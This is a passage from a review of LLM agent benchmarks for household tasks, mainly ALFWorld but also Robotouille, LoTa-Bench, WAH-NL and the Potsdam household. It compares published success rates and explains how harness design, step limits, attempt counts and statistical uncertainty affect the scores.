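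A world model is less effective without verified rules. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that considers up to eight commands at each step. A language model predicts the game's reply to each command, and an evaluator assigns a cost $C$ from 0 to 100, based on progress and risk. Each command gets a weight proportional to $e^{-C/10}$. If two commands have costs of 10 and 40, the first gets about 95 percent of the weight. A final call to the language model uses these weights to choose a command.

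The table gives success rates in percent on 134 games with a limit of 30 steps.

| Model | ReAct, one try | World-model agent, one try | World-model agent, best of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 20.1 | 65.7 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.9 | 28.4 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.8 | 64.9 | 92.5 |

Comparing several commands explains little of the agent's gain over ReAct. With Gemma, the agent completed 60.4 percent of the games when it considered only one command per step, three times ReAct's score. Removing its memory of earlier experience lowered the score from 65.7 to 56.7 percent. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the rest of the design, perhaps because the agent reconsiders each command before using it. The agent took 6.7 seconds per step, compared with 0.5 for ReAct.

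Stored instructions can help without any prediction. *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking* (2026) gives an unchanged model a library of written procedures, and a separate component chooses among them based on the agent's progress. The agent completed 88.3 percent of the unseen games within 30 steps, 21.4 percentage points more than without the library. Three other methods, in which the acting model rewrote its own record of progress at every step, reached between 49 and 75 percent.

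### Can these agents plan, or have they mastered six kinds of chore?

The standard test games can't answer this question, because even the unseen ones contain the same six types of chore as the training games. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes the test games as too similar to the training tasks and proposes testing agents on types of chore left out of training. ALFWorld's hand-written expert also shows that an agent can get a high score without general planning ability.

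In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative test: they trained Qwen3-4B on four types of chore, then tested it on cooling and two-object chores as well. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with their own method, LaMer, which trains a model over up to three consecutive attempts at the same game. The model writes a reflection after each failure, and earlier attempts earn credit for a later success. If the second attempt succeeds, for instance, the first gets 60 percent of that reward. This gives the model a reason to explore on its first attempt, even if that attempt fails.

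| Chore | In training? | No training (%) | Ordinary reinforcement learning (%) | LaMer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | yes | 91.9 | 95.5 | 97.7 |
| Examine in light | yes | 52.9 | 83.0 | 100.0 |
| Clean and place | yes | 48.4 | 67.9 | 90.2 |
| Heat and place | yes | 44.8 | 86.6 | 89.5 |
| Cool and place | no | 42.8 | 58.1 | 81.0 |
| Pick two and place | no | 21.2 | 36.0 | 50.2 |

Some of what the models learned transferred, since ordinary training raised the success rate by about 15 points on both held-out chores. But the success rate on heating rose by 42 points, even though cooling requires the same sequence of steps with a fridge instead of a microwave. A model that had learned the general idea of treating an object before delivering it should have improved by similar amounts on heating and cooling.

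The two-object chores are stronger evidence of narrow learning. The model trained in the ordinary way delivered one object 95.5 percent of the time. If it could deliver a second object just as reliably, it would deliver both about 91 percent of the time, but it did so only 36 percent of the time. Step limits and the extra searching may explain part of this gap, but *AttnSR* found that agents whose training includes two-object chores can complete nearly all of them. This suggests that the model in Jiang and colleagues' test had learned to deliver one object but not to repeat the routine for a second.

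LaMer transferred better, but its advantage is hard to interpret because the results table doesn't list the number of attempts allowed. LaMer is designed to learn from failed attempts, so it would benefit more from extra tries.

An agent can transfer well to new types of chores if training changes only the program around the model. *ADIAS* (2026) automatically improved an agent's design using 153 training games and 15 validation games, all cleaning chores. The resulting agent completed 94.0 percent of the 134 test games, which include all six types of chores, while the best competing method completed 78.4 percent. Even if the *ADIAS* agent completed all 31 cleaning games, it must have completed at least 92 percent of the others. Perhaps the new design improved skills that every chore needs, such as searching and recovering from errors, and the language model's original training had already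 covered what household objects such as fridges are for.

Real users would also word their requests in more varied ways. When Shridhar and colleagues replaced the standard goals with ones people had written, BUTLER's success rate in unseen rooms of the visual simulator fell from 10 to 3 percent. The new goals included 66 verbs and 189 nouns that BUTLER had not seen in training. A modern language model would probably understand most of these words, but the standard games don't test this.

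A test in a different environment would reveal more about general planning. *AttnSR*, Chen and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all trained a separate model for each environment, so their ALFWorld scores don't show what those models could do elsewhere. The training methods also work in other environments, but less well. The model that *AttnSR* trained and tested on ScienceWorld completed 30.9 percent of its test tasks, compared with 97.1 percent for its ALFWorld model.

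## How do current models score, and how far can the scores be compared?

General-purpose models from 2025 and 2026 that weren't trained on ALFWorld score from about 15 to nearly 100 percent on it. Much of this range comes from how researchers run the test. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, an open model from Google, completed 20 percent of the games in one 2026 study and 93 percent in another.

### How did nine models do on six games?

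*Cloud vs. Local Multimodal Models for Embodied Task Planning* (Benke, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, tested nine models on six unseen games, one of each type. Seven were open models that Benke ran in compressed form on consumer graphics cards, and two were online services. Each model played every game ten times from text alone. All except DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which can't read images, then played each game ten more times with a picture of the current view added. The models succeeded in 816 of the 1,020 episodes (80 percent).

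Each response had to contain exactly one action, written as a tool call (a structured request with named fields, such as the object and the appliance). A program translated the call into an ordinary ALFWorld command. In early trials without tool calls, small models added explanations, gave several commands at once or misspelled them, so Benke couldn't easily tell formatting errors from planning errors. The prompt explained the commands and their main preconditions but included no solved example or list of admissible actions. When ALFWorld returned "Nothing happens", the program also warned the model not to repeat the command.

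| Model | Text only (successes of 60) | Text and image (successes of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 60 | 52 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59 | 56 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 57 | 53 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 56 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54 | 45 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 51 | 51 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 42 | 35 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 12 | 23 |

Gemma-4-12B often kept writing without stopping, and 84 of its 120 episodes ended because a response took longer than 120 seconds. Benke blames the compressed version and the server settings, not the model family. The other eight models completed 87 percent of their episodes.

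Pictures didn't help most models. The text already named every visible object, while the picture showed only one view of the room and sometimes barely showed the object the agent needed.

The next table gives the results for each game. Its second column is the number of commands in the expert's solution.

| Game | Expert's commands | Text only (of 90) | Text and image (of 80) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
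| Put a mug on a desk | 4 | 83 | 75 | 92.9 |
| Examine a bowl with the desk lamp | 4 | 58 | 27 | 50.0 |
| Put a clean bowl in a cabinet | 6 | 79 | 67 | 85.9 |
| Put a cool mug in a cabinet | 6 | 83 | 74 | 92.4 |
| Put a hot apple in the fridge | 7 | 68 | 56 | 72.9 |
| Put two CDs in a safe | 9 | 76 | 70 | 85.9 |

The lamp game has one of the two shortest solutions but the worst results. Benke traces many of the failures to the wording of the goal. The game requires the agent to hold the bowl and switch on the lamp, but models examined the bowl or the lamp, or tried to pick up the lamp. These are reasonable ways to read the goal, so the failures aren't purely due to poor planning. Still, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the game in all ten text-only attempts.

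Of the 204 failed episodes, 110 reached the limit of 50 commands, 93 ended because the model took too long to respond, and one ended after five invalid responses in a row. Tool calls had therefore almost eliminated formatting failures. Apart from Gemma-4-12B's failures, nearly all were episodes that reached the command limit.

Scores on these six games probably don't predict scores on the full test. The games use only two rooms, and Benke chose them partly because they also worked with images. Attempting each game ten times shows how reliably a model completes it, but even a perfect score of 60 covers only six of the 134 unseen games.

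### How do the strongest models do on the full test?

No one seems to have published a score for the strongest models of late 2026, with reasoning turned on, across all 134 of ALFWorld's unseen games. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) describes one ALFWorld task that OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable completed in six and seven rounds respectively, but a single task can't establish a success rate. The closest result is the 97.0 percent that *Organize then Retrieve* reported for an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

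The newest models with full results were tested with reasoning turned off. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, GPT-6 Luna completed 55.2 percent of the unseen games, and the best of the six agents, Decider v1.2, completed 64.2 percent. Qwen3.8-27B completed 38.8 percent when the researchers used its written answer and 58.2 percent of the same games when they used the probabilities of its first token.

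*ACCORD* (2026) tested two other recent models with ReAct on 109 games from the unseen split. GPT-5-mini completed 77 of them (70.6 percent) and Qwen3.5-27B completed 88 (80.7 percent).

Many 2026 papers still represent commercial models with GPT-4o at 48.0 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.3 percent, figures taken from earlier publications. At least one paper copied the results wrongly. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) and *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) both list Gemini at 69.0 percent on heating and 26.6 percent on cooling. Chen and colleagues print the same numbers in the same order but under different headings, which gives Gemini 26.6 percent on heating and 69.0 percent on examining an object in light.

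The copied GPT-4o score is also far below other researchers' results. *SGG-ReflAct* reports that GPT-4o completed 78.4 percent of 134 games without writing any thoughts. It completed 86 percent of the cooling games and 52 percent of the heating games. In the older results, it did much better on heating than on cooling, so the ranking of chores by difficulty can also depend on the study.

### Why does the same model get such different scores?

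The table compares published scores for three recent models, none of them trained on ALFWorld. *EnactOpt* (Feng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports two of the scores for GPT-5.4-mini.

| Model | Study and agent | Games | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Lu and colleagues, ReAct | 134 | 20.1 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Benke, text only | 6, ten times each | 93.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Lu and colleagues, ReAct | 134 | 14.9 |
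| Qwen3.5-9B | Benke, text only | 6, ten times each | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Lu and colleagues, ReAct | 134 | 38.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Feng and colleagues, official program | 274 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Singh and colleagues, no reasoning | 50 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Singh and colleagues, reasoning | 50 | 71.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Feng and colleagues, revised program | 274 | 92.7 |

The choice of games can't explain all of this. Liu and colleagues' ReAct agent, also built on Qwen3.5-9B, completed 81.3 percent of its ALFWorld games, more than five times the rate Lu and colleagues found.

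Feng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the program around a model affects its score, because they changed the program while keeping the model and the 274 test games the same. Their first version of the program, built by hand, completed 66.1 percent of the games. A language model then studied episodes from 30 training games and rewrote the instructions and the code that selects what the tested model sees. Among other changes, it extended the visible history from two turns to 50 and revised the advice on searching and on commands that do nothing. The final version completed 113 more games than the official program.

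### Which choices in the test change the score?

Papers don't all test on the same ALFWorld games. *Agentic Critical Training* reports separate scores for the 140 seen and 134 unseen games, while *GainCtrl* (2026) uses a different set of 200 test tasks. Unseen games are harder for some agents but not for others. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with GiGPO completed 97.1 percent of the seen games and 91.8 percent of the unseen ones. But ALFWorld's rule-based expert did better on the unseen games than on the seen ones.

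*My FAULT* (2026) stops episodes after 30 steps, *EVOKE* (2026) after 50, and *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) after 20. None of them measures how the limit affects the score, but the episode lengths in *AttnSR*, whose agent had no fixed limit, suggest that a 30-step limit would have lowered that agent's score by roughly seven points.

*EVOKE* shows the list of admissible actions at every step, while Benke withholds it. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* removed the list, and none of its six models completed a single game. The GiGPO-trained model, for instance, wrote "coffee table 1" where the game expected "coffeetable 1".

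The list also shows where objects are, because it includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only when the bowl is there. When the researchers kept the list but blanked out every observation, the GiGPO-trained model still completed 74.6 percent of the unseen games. When they also added false "take" commands to the list, it completed only 23.9 percent.

**Invalid responses.** *EVOKE* sends the game whatever the model writes, so a badly formatted command uses up a step. In Benke's test, an invalid response doesn't count toward the 50 steps.

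Yao and colleagues put two solved examples in the prompt, while Benke used none. Bhambri and colleagues found that older models almost always failed when the examples showed a different type of chore from the one being tested.

**The number of attempts.** Lu and colleagues also report the share of games an agent completed at least once in five attempts. With GPT-5.4-mini, this measure raised ReAct's score from 38.8 to 48.5 percent and their own agent's score by nearly 28 points. If every game were equally hard and the attempts were independent, five attempts would have raised ReAct's score to

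$$1 - (1 - 0.388)^5 \approx 91\%.$$

The actual gain was much smaller, so ReAct must have failed mostly on the same games each time. Lu and colleagues' agent keeps its memory between episodes, which may be one reason it gained more from extra attempts.

Scores depend on whether a paper reports its best run or an average. Yao and colleagues' best ReAct prompt scored 14 points above the average of their six prompts. *Agentic Critical Training* reports the mean of three evaluation runs, and *EVOKE* reports the median of three.

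### How much of a difference could be chance?

If an agent's true success rate is $p$ and it plays $n$ independent games once each, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a success rate of 95 percent on 134 games, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points and the margin of error is about 3.7 points either way. The margin is wider for lower scores. Yang and colleagues report a 95 percent interval of 81 to 92 percent for an agent that completed 116 of the 134 games.

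Scores for a single type of chore are much less certain. There are 17 unseen two-object games, so each is worth 5.9 percentage points. An agent that completes 16 of them could plausibly have a true success rate from 73 to 99 percent, and one that completes all 17 could still have a true rate of about 80 percent.

Studies sometimes report different numbers of games for the same type. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) lists 13 two-object games among the 134, while *EVOKE* and *My FAULT* both list 17.

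Qu reports a score of 98.7 percent for Active Epistemic Control, compared with 98.3 percent for WALL-E 2.0. One game out of 134 is 0.75 points, so the difference is about half a game. Each score has a standard error of about 1 point, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A difference of 0.4 points is therefore far too small to show that either agent is better. A test would need about 14,500 games per agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

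The gap also depends on Qu's averaging method, which gives each type of chore equal weight, so a game counts for more if its type has fewer games. A failed two-object game lowers the average by 1.0 point, a cooling game by 0.8 and a heating game by 0.7. The scores for each type suggest that Qu's agent failed one heating game and one cooling game, while WALL-E 2.0 failed one heating game and one two-object game. If every game counted equally, both would have scored 98.5 percent (132 out of 134).

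Qu also lists 97 percent for heating, which isn't possible from one run of 23 games, since one failure gives 95.7 percent. The figure may be an average over several runs.

Repeating the same games reduces the effect of random variation between attempts, but it doesn't make the set of games more representative. *My FAULT* runs each of the 134 games three times, so its 402 episodes cover only 134 different problems. *EVOKE* accounts for this by grouping results by game when it calculates its margins of error.

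### Are the games faulty, or do the models already know them?

Every unseen game in the text version is solvable. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* describes a script that searches in a fixed order, based on where each kind of object usually was in the training games. The script completed all 134 unseen games in an average of 9.7 steps.

The script failed two of the 140 seen games. In one, the ladle was on the dining table, which came after 27 cabinets in the search order. In the other, the missing CDs were on a desk that shared a location with a drawer, and the game ignored "go to desk 1" because the script was already at that location. An agent could probably avoid this by going somewhere else first.

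The visual version has more serious faults. Benke found that some games that worked in text couldn't be completed with images, most clearly those involving a fridge. The simulator drew the held object in front of the agent, where it could hit the fridge and block the agent's way. Benke excluded these games and chose a cooling game with a mug small enough to avoid the collision.

There is little direct evidence on whether the models' original training data included test material, a problem known as contamination. The games and many solved episodes have been public for years, so recent models may well have been trained on some of them. *How Much, Then Where* reports that its training and test sets share no games, but the underlying model could still have been trained on the test games earlier.

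*Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* provides some indirect evidence that Qwen2.5-7B hadn't memorized the object locations in ALFWorld's unseen games. Before any ALFWorld training, the model completed 18.7 percent of these games, and 36.6 percent when the prompt named a receptacle that held the object. The hint wouldn't have helped a model that had memorized the locations. The model still failed nearly two-thirds of the games with the hint, so finding the object wasn't its only problem. After GiGPO training, the same hint raised its success rate from 91.8 to 99.3 percent, which suggests that most of its remaining failures came from searching. These results don't rule out contamination in models newer than Qwen2.5, which dates from 2024.

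### What must a report of an ALFWorld score state?

A reader needs the following information to interpret a score:

- **The agent:** the exact model, whether reasoning was on, whether it had trained on ALFWorld, and what the surrounding program added, including rules, memory and any copy of the game.
- **The games:** which split, how many games of each type, and how the researchers chose them if they used only some.
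- **The input:** the full prompt, any solved examples and their types, how much history the model saw, and whether it saw the admissible actions.
- **The limits:** the step budget, any time limit, and whether invalid responses used up steps.
- **The calculation:** the number of attempts per game, whether the score is a best, median or average result, and whether it weights games or types of chore equally.
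- **The uncertainty:** the number of successes and a margin of error that treats repeated attempts at one game as related.
- **The source of each comparison:** whether the researchers ran the other agents themselves, under the same conditions, or copied earlier scores.

Researchers should also publish the result of every game. Two agents with the same score may have failed different games, and comparing results game by game can detect smaller differences than comparing two percentages.

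## Do other household benchmarks show the same difficulties?

Agents on other household benchmarks make many of the same mistakes as in ALFWorld. They skip steps, search badly and repeat commands that don't work. These benchmarks also have difficulties that ALFWorld doesn't, such as cooking that takes time, requests with several goals in different rooms, and games that end only when the agent declares it has finished.

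In *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025), the agent cooks, and some steps take time. *LOTA-BENCH* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) scores household plans automatically and includes WAH-NL, a set of requests with several goals each. *ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later made WAH-NL harder by hiding the contents of rooms and cupboards until the agent looks. *Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Table, Book on Shelf* (Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) introduces a text-based household environment that records what kind of error the agent makes.

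| Benchmark | Sample request | Test tasks | What the agent sees | How it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotouille | make a lettuce chicken sandwich | 10 recipes with delays and 10 without, each in 10 kitchens | every item, and the valid actions | names an action, such as "Move robot1 from stove1 to sink1" |
| LoTa-Bench | put an apple and a cupcake on the coffee table | 208 from ALFRED, 100 from WAH-NL | the request and its own earlier steps | picks a skill from a list, such as "find an apple" |
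| WAH-NL in *ReAcTree* | put a wine and a juice on the coffee table | 100 | what is visible from where it is | picks an action, such as "open fridge 1" |
| Potsdam household | put a pillow on the counter, a book on the shelf and a plate on the table | 128 | what is visible in the current room | writes a command after a ">" sign |

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses 50 ALFWorld tasks as its household environment, one of eight, so its household results aren't separate evidence.

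### What changes when cooking takes time?

A Robotouille agent sees the position and condition of every item, so it never has to search. It can hold only one item at a time, and it can use a stove or cutting board only when that station has exactly one item on it. Every action takes effect immediately in the synchronous tasks, while in the asynchronous tasks food cooks and water boils as the agent does other things.

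The table compares two ways an agent could make a lettuce chicken sandwich: working while the chicken cooks, or waiting for it. In both cases, the agent starts at table 1, where there is a piece of raw chicken. The lettuce is on the cutting board, and there is a slice of bread on table 2 and another on table 3. The lettuce needs three cuts, and the chicken is ready three steps after the agent starts cooking it. These are the default settings in one of the simulator's example files.

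| Step | Works while the chicken cooks | Waits for the chicken |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | pick up chicken, go to stove, put it down, start cooking | the same |
| 5 | go to cutting board | do nothing |
| 6 | cut lettuce | do nothing |
| 7 | cut lettuce (chicken is ready) | do nothing (chicken is ready) |
| 8 | cut lettuce | pick up chicken |
| 9–11 | pick up lettuce, go to table 2, stack it on the bread | go to table 2, stack chicken on the bread, go to cutting board |
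| 12–15 | go to stove, pick up chicken, go to table 2, stack it | cut lettuce three times, pick it up |
| 16–17 | go to table 3, pick up bread | go to table 2, stack lettuce |
| 18–19 | go to table 2, stack bread: finished | go to table 3, pick up bread |
| 20–21 | | go to table 2, stack bread: finished |

The first agent avoids three steps of waiting but saves only two overall, because it has to walk back to the stove. An agent that dealt with the lettuce first, then cooked the chicken and waited for it, would need 22 steps.

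Delays enlarge the planning problem in two ways. First, the agent can leave a job unfinished and come back to it, so there are more possible orders. Say that one job is to start the chicken and later collect it, and the other is to cut the lettuce three times and then collect it. An agent that finishes each job before starting the next has two possible orders. If it can switch between them, it has

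$$\binom{6}{2} = 15.$$

Second, the state has to include the time left on each timer, since chicken that needs one more step is in a different state from chicken that needs three. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues estimate that $n$ timers with delays of $d$ steps multiply the number of states by $(d+1)^n$. With three-step delays, one timer multiplies it by 4 and three timers by 64.

As in ALFWorld, these counts make the task look harder than it is. For this sandwich, the simple rule of starting slow steps first and doing other work while they finish gives the better plan.

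### Why did ReAct complete so few of the cooking tasks?

With GPT-4o, ReAct completed 47 percent of the synchronous tasks and 11 percent of the asynchronous ones. With GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, it completed at most 11 percent of the synchronous tasks and none of the asynchronous ones. Gemini often pursued the goal of the solved example in its prompt instead of the goal it was given.

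The 36-point gap for GPT-4o overstates the effect of delays, because the asynchronous set also has more complicated recipes, such as soup and fries. For a fairer comparison, the researchers made cooking instant in the first three asynchronous recipes. GPT-4o completed 16 of 30 games without delays and 9 of 30 with them. Delays probably make the tasks harder, but with so few games this difference could be due to chance. On the other seven asynchronous recipes, GPT-4o completed only 2 of 70 games.

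Wasted time explains few of the failures. The step limit in this study is 1.5 times the optimal length, or 28 steps for the sandwich above, so the agent that waited would still have succeeded. GPT-4o did better when it gave priority to slow jobs, but it still completed only 16 percent of those games, compared with 6 percent of the others.

The largest group of asynchronous failures, about 53 percent, came from breaking the rule of one item per station. In one game, the agent needed a stove that had a slice of bread on it. It picked up the bread to clear the stove, then put it back to free its hands for the chicken, and repeated this until it ran out of steps. ALFWorld agents get stuck in similar loops. Reminding GPT-4o of the rules cut these failures from eight to four on the first three recipes, but the model completed only three more of the 30 games because it made other errors instead.

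In the synchronous tasks, 64 percent of failures involved misunderstanding the goal. Sometimes the agent left out an ingredient from the start or used one without cutting it first. Using an uncut ingredient resembles putting a cold mug on the table when the goal calls for a hot one.

GPT-4o also handled unexpected changes poorly. In one test, a cut ingredient could become whole again once per game, with a probability of one in three. On six recipes that require cutting, the number of completed games fell from 28 to 5 out of 60. The agent only had to cut the ingredient again, but it usually failed to do so unless the change happened right away. This version of ReAct keeps only its previous thought and action in the prompt, although it sees the full state of the kitchen at every step.

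### Do newer agents still struggle with delays?

Even with newer models, ReAct still fails most of the asynchronous tasks, but other agents do much better. *MemPlan* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) reports that ReAct with GPT-5.1 completed 63.6 percent of the synchronous tasks and 24.7 percent of the asynchronous ones. The next table gives asynchronous results from *MemPlan* and from *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, which introduces the GiG agent.

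| Agent | Model | Asynchronous tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | GPT-5.1 | 24.7 |
| MemPlan | Qwen2.5-7B and a planning program | 41.3 |
| ReAct | Qwen3-235B | 31 |
| ReCAP | Qwen3-235B | 35 |
| GiG | Qwen3-235B | 72 |
| GiG with past episodes | Qwen3-235B | 82 |

ReCAP divides a goal into a tree of subtasks. The GiG paper argues that such a tree handles delays poorly, because the agent has to finish one branch before it starts the next. If the first branch is filling a pot with water, the agent waits at the sink when it could be setting out a bowl. GiG instead records the states it has reached and the actions that connect them, and it can start a new subgoal at any time. ReCAP's small advantage over ReAct fits this explanation.

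But GiG also warns the model when it returns to an earlier state, and can use Robotouille's rules to show it the exact result of every valid action. The earlier lookahead experiment with Jev in ALFWorld showed that this kind of information alone can greatly improve an agent's choices. GiG's score therefore doesn't show how much better the model became at using waiting time.

MemPlan plans with Fast Downward, a planner that ALFWorld's engine also uses. A small language model only translates observations into facts and the planner's actions into commands. MemPlan completed 71.2 percent of the synchronous tasks, so it too did much worse with delays. Some of its failures may be translation errors, because Song and Hoehndorf trained the small model only on TextWorld games.

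Step limits also differ between studies. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues stop an episode at 1.5 times the optimal length, the GiG study at three times, and *ReCAP* (2025) at four times. If a sandwich takes at least ten steps to make, the agent therefore gets 15, 30 or 40 steps, respectively.

### Is it harder to satisfy several goals?

LoTa-Bench, by Choi, Yoon and colleagues, made it practical to test such requests on a large scale. In many earlier studies, people judged whether each plan had worked. LoTa-Bench instead runs the plan in a simulator and compares the final state with a list of conditions, such as a cupcake and an apple both being inside the fridge. For WAH-NL, the score is the share of conditions met, so an agent that delivers only the apple gets half credit.

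The planner in the study chooses one skill at a time and gets no observations. It also assumes the agent already knows where everything is, so "find an apple" leads the agent straight to the apple. The study tested GPT-3, GPT-4 and several families of open models, but it did not test ReAct. GPT-3 completed 21 percent of the ALFRED tasks and met 41 percent of the WAH-NL conditions. With a slightly different setup, GPT-4 scored 40 percent on ALFRED and 34 percent on WAH-NL.

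These models are long out of date, but their mistakes show that household tasks can be hard even without a search. In 60 percent of the 162 GPT-3 failures examined on ALFRED, the model chose the wrong action or object, such as picking up a tomato it should have sliced. Another 13 percent happened because it couldn't see the room, as when it reached for something in a closed drawer.

LoTa-Bench also found that training on one household benchmark can make a model worse at another. After training on ALFRED, a version of LLaMA with 30 billion parameters completed 60 percent of ALFRED tasks, up from 14 percent, but the share of conditions it met on WAH-NL fell from 32 percent to 10 percent. Transfer can be much worse when the whole environment changes than when only the type of chore does. When Jiang and colleagues left two types of chore out of ALFWorld training, success on those chores still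 rose.

*ReAcTree* uses WAH-NL with hidden objects and up to 200 decisions per task. The agent starts in one of several rooms, and entering a room reveals its furniture but not what is inside a closed fridge. A ReAct agent has to handle the whole request in one growing history. A ReAcTree agent can also divide its goal into subgoals and give each one to a new agent, which is the same language model with a separate prompt and history. That agent can divide its own subgoal further. The parent chooses one of three ways to run the new agents:

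- **Sequence.** They run in order, and the sequence stops if one fails.
- **Fallback.** They run in order until one succeeds. This suits a search, since a second agent can try the bedroom if the first finds nothing in the kitchen.
- **Parallel.** They all run, even if one fails, and the majority result counts. Despite the name, they take turns.

The agents share a working memory that lists where they have seen each movable object. Each agent also retrieves examples similar to its own subgoal from an episodic memory of past attempts.

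In one task, the agent had to put a wine and a juice on the coffee table. ReAcTree assigned each drink to a separate agent and searched several rooms. ReAct stayed in the kitchen and never found the wine, which was in the bedroom.

The next table compares the two methods on the same models. It gives the percentage of the 100 tasks in which the agent met every condition.

| Memory available | Qwen2.5-7B, ReAct | Qwen2.5-7B, ReAcTree | Qwen2.5-72B, ReAct | Qwen2.5-72B, ReAcTree |
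|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 | 2 | 13 | 31 |
| Working memory | 6 | 1 | 18 | 47 |
| Episodic memory | 10 | 18 | 26 | 48 |
| Both | 13 | 37 | 31 | 61 |

With the larger model, dividing the goal helped in every case, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. The smaller model benefited only when given relevant examples. Without episodic memory, both methods used one fixed example from a random training task, and the smaller model seems to have had trouble following the longer ReAcTree example.

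Much of the benefit came from better searching. With both memories but only sequences available, the larger model completed 46 percent of the tasks. Adding fallback brought this back to 61 percent, and adding parallel made no further difference.

The larger ReAct agent met 54 percent of the individual conditions, and ReAcTree met 80 percent. If every task had two independent conditions, agents with these rates would complete 29 and 63 percent of tasks, close to the actual 31 and 61 percent. The match is partly luck, because some tasks have three or four conditions and one bad search can cause several to fail. Still, an agent can fail most tasks with several conditions just by being unreliable at each one, as with ALFWorld's two-object chores.

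ReAcTree's remaining failures seem similar to those on other household benchmarks. Choi, Kim and colleagues sorted 39 of them and found 13 search failures, 12 mistakes in carrying out a subgoal and 10 ambiguous requests, such as one for "2 drinks". Only four came from dividing the goal into subgoals badly.

The newest of the seven models tested is Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model from 2025. It completed 33 percent of the tasks with ReAct and 49 percent with ReAcTree. These scores don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

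### Are longer plans to blame?

Longer plans are only one reason for these failures. Robotouille shows the effect of length most clearly because nothing is hidden from the agent. GPT-4o completed at most 30 percent of the games for each synchronous recipe of more than 40 steps, but among shorter recipes, length did not predict success well. GPT-4o completed 70 percent of games for a cheese sandwich and 40 percent for a hamburger, though both take ten steps. It completed 80 percent for a sandwich with lettuce and tomato, which takes 24 steps, and 10 percent for potato soup, the shortest asynchronous recipe at 19 steps.

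Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that the agent did better on recipes that resembled the solved example in its prompt. This fits what Bhambri and colleagues found in ALFWorld. However, each recipe has only ten games, so some of the differences between recipes may be due to chance.

The Potsdam household makes it easier to separate formatting errors from failed plans. The agent has to deliver three objects and can walk only between connected rooms. It gets no list of valid commands. It must put ">" before each command and write "> done" when it finishes. A game counts as lost if the agent declares success too early, and as aborted if it breaks the format or reaches 50 turns.

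In the easy games, the objects are in plain view near a single destination. In the hard games, they are in closed containers farther away, and each object has its own destination. The table shows results for five of the 14 models. Its easy and hard columns cover games in which the agent could carry any number of objects and wrote only one command per turn.

| Model | Easy games completed (of 16) | Hard games completed (of 16) | All 128 games: lost (%) | All 128 games: aborted (%) |
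|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 13 | 13 | 12.5 | 14.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 | 12 | 25.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 7 | 41.4 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 6 | 50.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 12 | 2 | 25.8 | 39.1 |

Hidden objects and longer routes hurt the weaker models but made no difference to the two strongest. The hard games change both at once, so the results can't show which matters more. Qwen's drop from 12 to 2 overstates its trouble with planning, because the game aborted 8 of its 16 hard attempts.

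Another difficulty in some of the easy games is that the house has both a table and a side table, and models often put everything on the first one they saw. When Claude failed an easy game of the kind shown in the report's table, it typically scored zero out of three, which is consistent with taking all three objects to the wrong place. It did better on individual deliveries in the hard games, where it met 92 percent of the conditions.

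o3-mini completed 73 percent of the 128 games, the best result in the study. Of its 34 failures, 18 were aborted games and 16 were losses, so more than half weren't wrong claims of success. Jordan and colleagues found that a missing ">" sign was the most common cause of these aborts. Supplying the sign automatically might have raised o3-mini's score without any improvement in planning.

Half of the games also required the model to write its next few actions every turn. o3-mini completed 40 of 64 games with this requirement and 54 of 64 without it. Its aborted games rose from 5 to 13 and its lost games from 5 to 11, so the drop reflects both more broken formatting and worse play. Early in a game, models tended to write plans such as "find kitchen", which the game can't carry out.

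The study didn't test ReAct, and its newest models date from early 2025. Its more lasting contribution is that it records lost and aborted games separately. In ALFWorld, by contrast, the game ends automatically when the agent meets the goal, so the success rate doesn't measure whether the agent can detect that it has finished.

### What do the newest household tests add?

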